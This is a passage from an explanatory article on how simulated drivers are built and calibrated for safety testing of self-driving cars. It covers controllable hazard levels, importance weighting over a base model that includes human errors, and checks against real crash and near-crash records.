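Here *G̃* is the list of four ratings and η is the noise. A tester can later set λ by hand to get, say, a slower or gentler driver. In tests, setting λ this way shifted the speed and acceleration ratings by more than eight points, but the safety and road ratings by only about 0.6. The scales differ, but Lu and colleagues expected a smaller effect on the safety and road ratings, because every driver has a speed at every moment, while collisions and near misses are too rare to provide much training signal.

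An earlier version rated safety only for drivers who came within fixed limits of another road user, and its safety control had no measurable effect. Letting the rating fade with distance made the control work. However, the reported results are for agents steered towards safer driving, and a tester looking for hazards needs to steer them towards less safe driving.

CNeVA's realism score was 0.7145, compared with 0.7855 for SMART-R1 in the same table. The gap lies mainly in collisions and road departures, and Lu and colleagues attribute it to errors that accumulate over eight seconds. The gap is therefore weak evidence that controllability itself reduces realism. ECoSim's gains in realism are equally hard to interpret. Its score rose from 0.7728 to 0.7984 with sketched paths, but the sketches came from the recorded future, which gave the model part of the answer.

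*RADE* (2025) comes closer to controlling hazards because its model takes a desired level of risk as an input. In one experiment, the team increased traffic volume along with the risk level, and the average crash rate rose from 7.3% at the lowest setting to 88.9% at the highest. As with Baidu's aggressiveness setting, a tester still has to find out how often each level of risk occurs on real roads.

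### A base model, a hazard sampler and weights

One way to reconcile fidelity with hazard testing is to use a base model that reproduces human traffic, a separate sampler that makes hazards more common, and importance weights that convert the results back to real frequencies. Liu and colleagues take this approach. Their base model includes explicit human errors, because a model fitted to ordinary driving may get the rate of dangerous events wrong.

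In simplified form, such a base model is a mixture:

$$p_0(s) = (1-\varepsilon)\,p_{\text{ordinary}}(s) + \varepsilon\,p_{\text{error}}(s)$$

Let ε be the probability that a driver makes a serious mistake during rollout *s*. Suppose ε is one in 10,000 and 5% of these mistakes lead to a crash with the tested vehicle. The true crash probability is then five in a million, and the sampler's weighted results give the same value on average.

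The explicit mistakes are necessary because weights cannot restore a hazard that the base model rules out. If the base model gives a driver's failure to brake a probability of zero, every rollout with that failure also has a weight of zero, however often the sampler produces it. An agent that always takes its most probable movement has this problem.

Weights also don't correct the base model's errors. Suppose in the same example that model errors cause ordinary simulated drivers to hit the tested vehicle in 0.07% of rollouts, the lowest rate in the Apollo World table. The estimate is then about 705 crashes per million rollouts instead of five. A developer who wants to estimate a crash rate therefore has good reason to train false collisions out of the base model, as Baidu did, as long as another part of the simulator reintroduces real human mistakes. Yan and colleagues divide their roundabout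 model in a similar way.

The hard part is choosing the rates of the mistakes. Liu and colleagues multiply the probability of each type of error *i* by a factor *I*ᵢ, and predict the frequency of each type of crash *k* as

$$\hat{R}_k = \sum_i A_{k,i}\, I_i$$

where *A*ₖ,ᵢ is the contribution of error *i* to crash type *k*. They choose the factors that bring these predictions closest to real crash statistics. No factor may go below 0.5 or above 2 in one round of calibration, because the formula is only accurate for small changes.

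Different mixtures of errors can fit the same crash statistics. Suppose that inattention and misjudged distance each cause half of all rear-end crashes in the simulator. Scaling inattention by 1.5 and misjudged distance by 0.5 would then predict the same number of rear-end crashes as leaving both unchanged. Other types of crash may help to separate the two causes, but if they don't, calibration can't determine which mixture is right. The mixture matters when testing a planner that brakes unexpectedly, because inattentive drivers would hit the car more often than drivers who only misjudge distances.

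### Crash and near-crash data

Comparing simulated crashes with real ones can show whether a sampler produces the right kind of hazard. *Human Behavior-Informed Crash Scenario Generation with Real-World Crash Priors* (Peng, Guo and colleagues, 2026) compared simulated crashes with crashes reconstructed from SHRP2, a large American study of everyday driving. In the last four seconds before impact, real drivers mostly braked, and braked harder as the collision approached. In two adversarial simulators, STRIVE and LD-scene, the attacking vehicles mostly kept accelerating. A planner that copes with drivers who accelerate towards it may still fail when a driver notices the danger too late and brakes.

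Peng and colleagues' own simulator, CrashSim, searches for a real crash that resembles the current scene and steers a diffusion model towards a similar sequence of events. It reproduced the braking and the mix of crash types much better than the other two. Part of this match is built in, because CrashSim takes both the braking and the crash types from real crash data. They chose to look up individual crashes because complete recordings are too few and too inconsistent to train a general crash model.

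Reconstructed crashes show what happens in a crash, but not how often crashes occur. To estimate that rate, researchers need continuous recordings over a known distance, including all the uneventful driving. They would also need unsmoothed tracks and views that cover what each driver was reacting to. Near-crashes would provide most of the evidence because there are more of them. According to *Simulating the Unseen*, the SHRP2 driving study recorded thousands of near-crashes but only hundreds of crashes.

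With such data, Baidu could test whether its reinforcement learning removed hazards as well as errors. It would set aside a stretch of recorded driving and count the near-crashes of one kind, such as a following car that brakes hard and stops less than a metre away. It would then simulate the same amount of driving many times with the agents from before and after reinforcement learning. The simulated rate should fall towards the recorded rate if the training removed only errors, and below the recorded rate if it also removed hazards.

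This would not take many events. If the recordings contain 30 near-crashes and the simulator produces 15 on average over the same distance, the difference is very unlikely to be chance. Apollo Go had driven more than 390 million kilometres by October 2026, so Baidu probably has enough recordings for several kinds of near-crash. The recordings would also show how people behave around a self-driving car.

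Reproducing near-crashes alone would not be enough, because in most of them somebody reacted in time. A model could reproduce them all and still leave out drivers who never look up. Comparing the ratio of crashes to near-crashes in the recordings and the simulator would help to reveal this. If the recordings contain one crash for every ten near-crashes and the simulator only one for every 1,000, the simulated drivers are too good at recovering at the last moment. If the simulator has one for every two, many of its crashes are probably simulation errors. Researchers would have to define near-crashes the same way in both, since a slightly looser definition could change the ratio severalfold.
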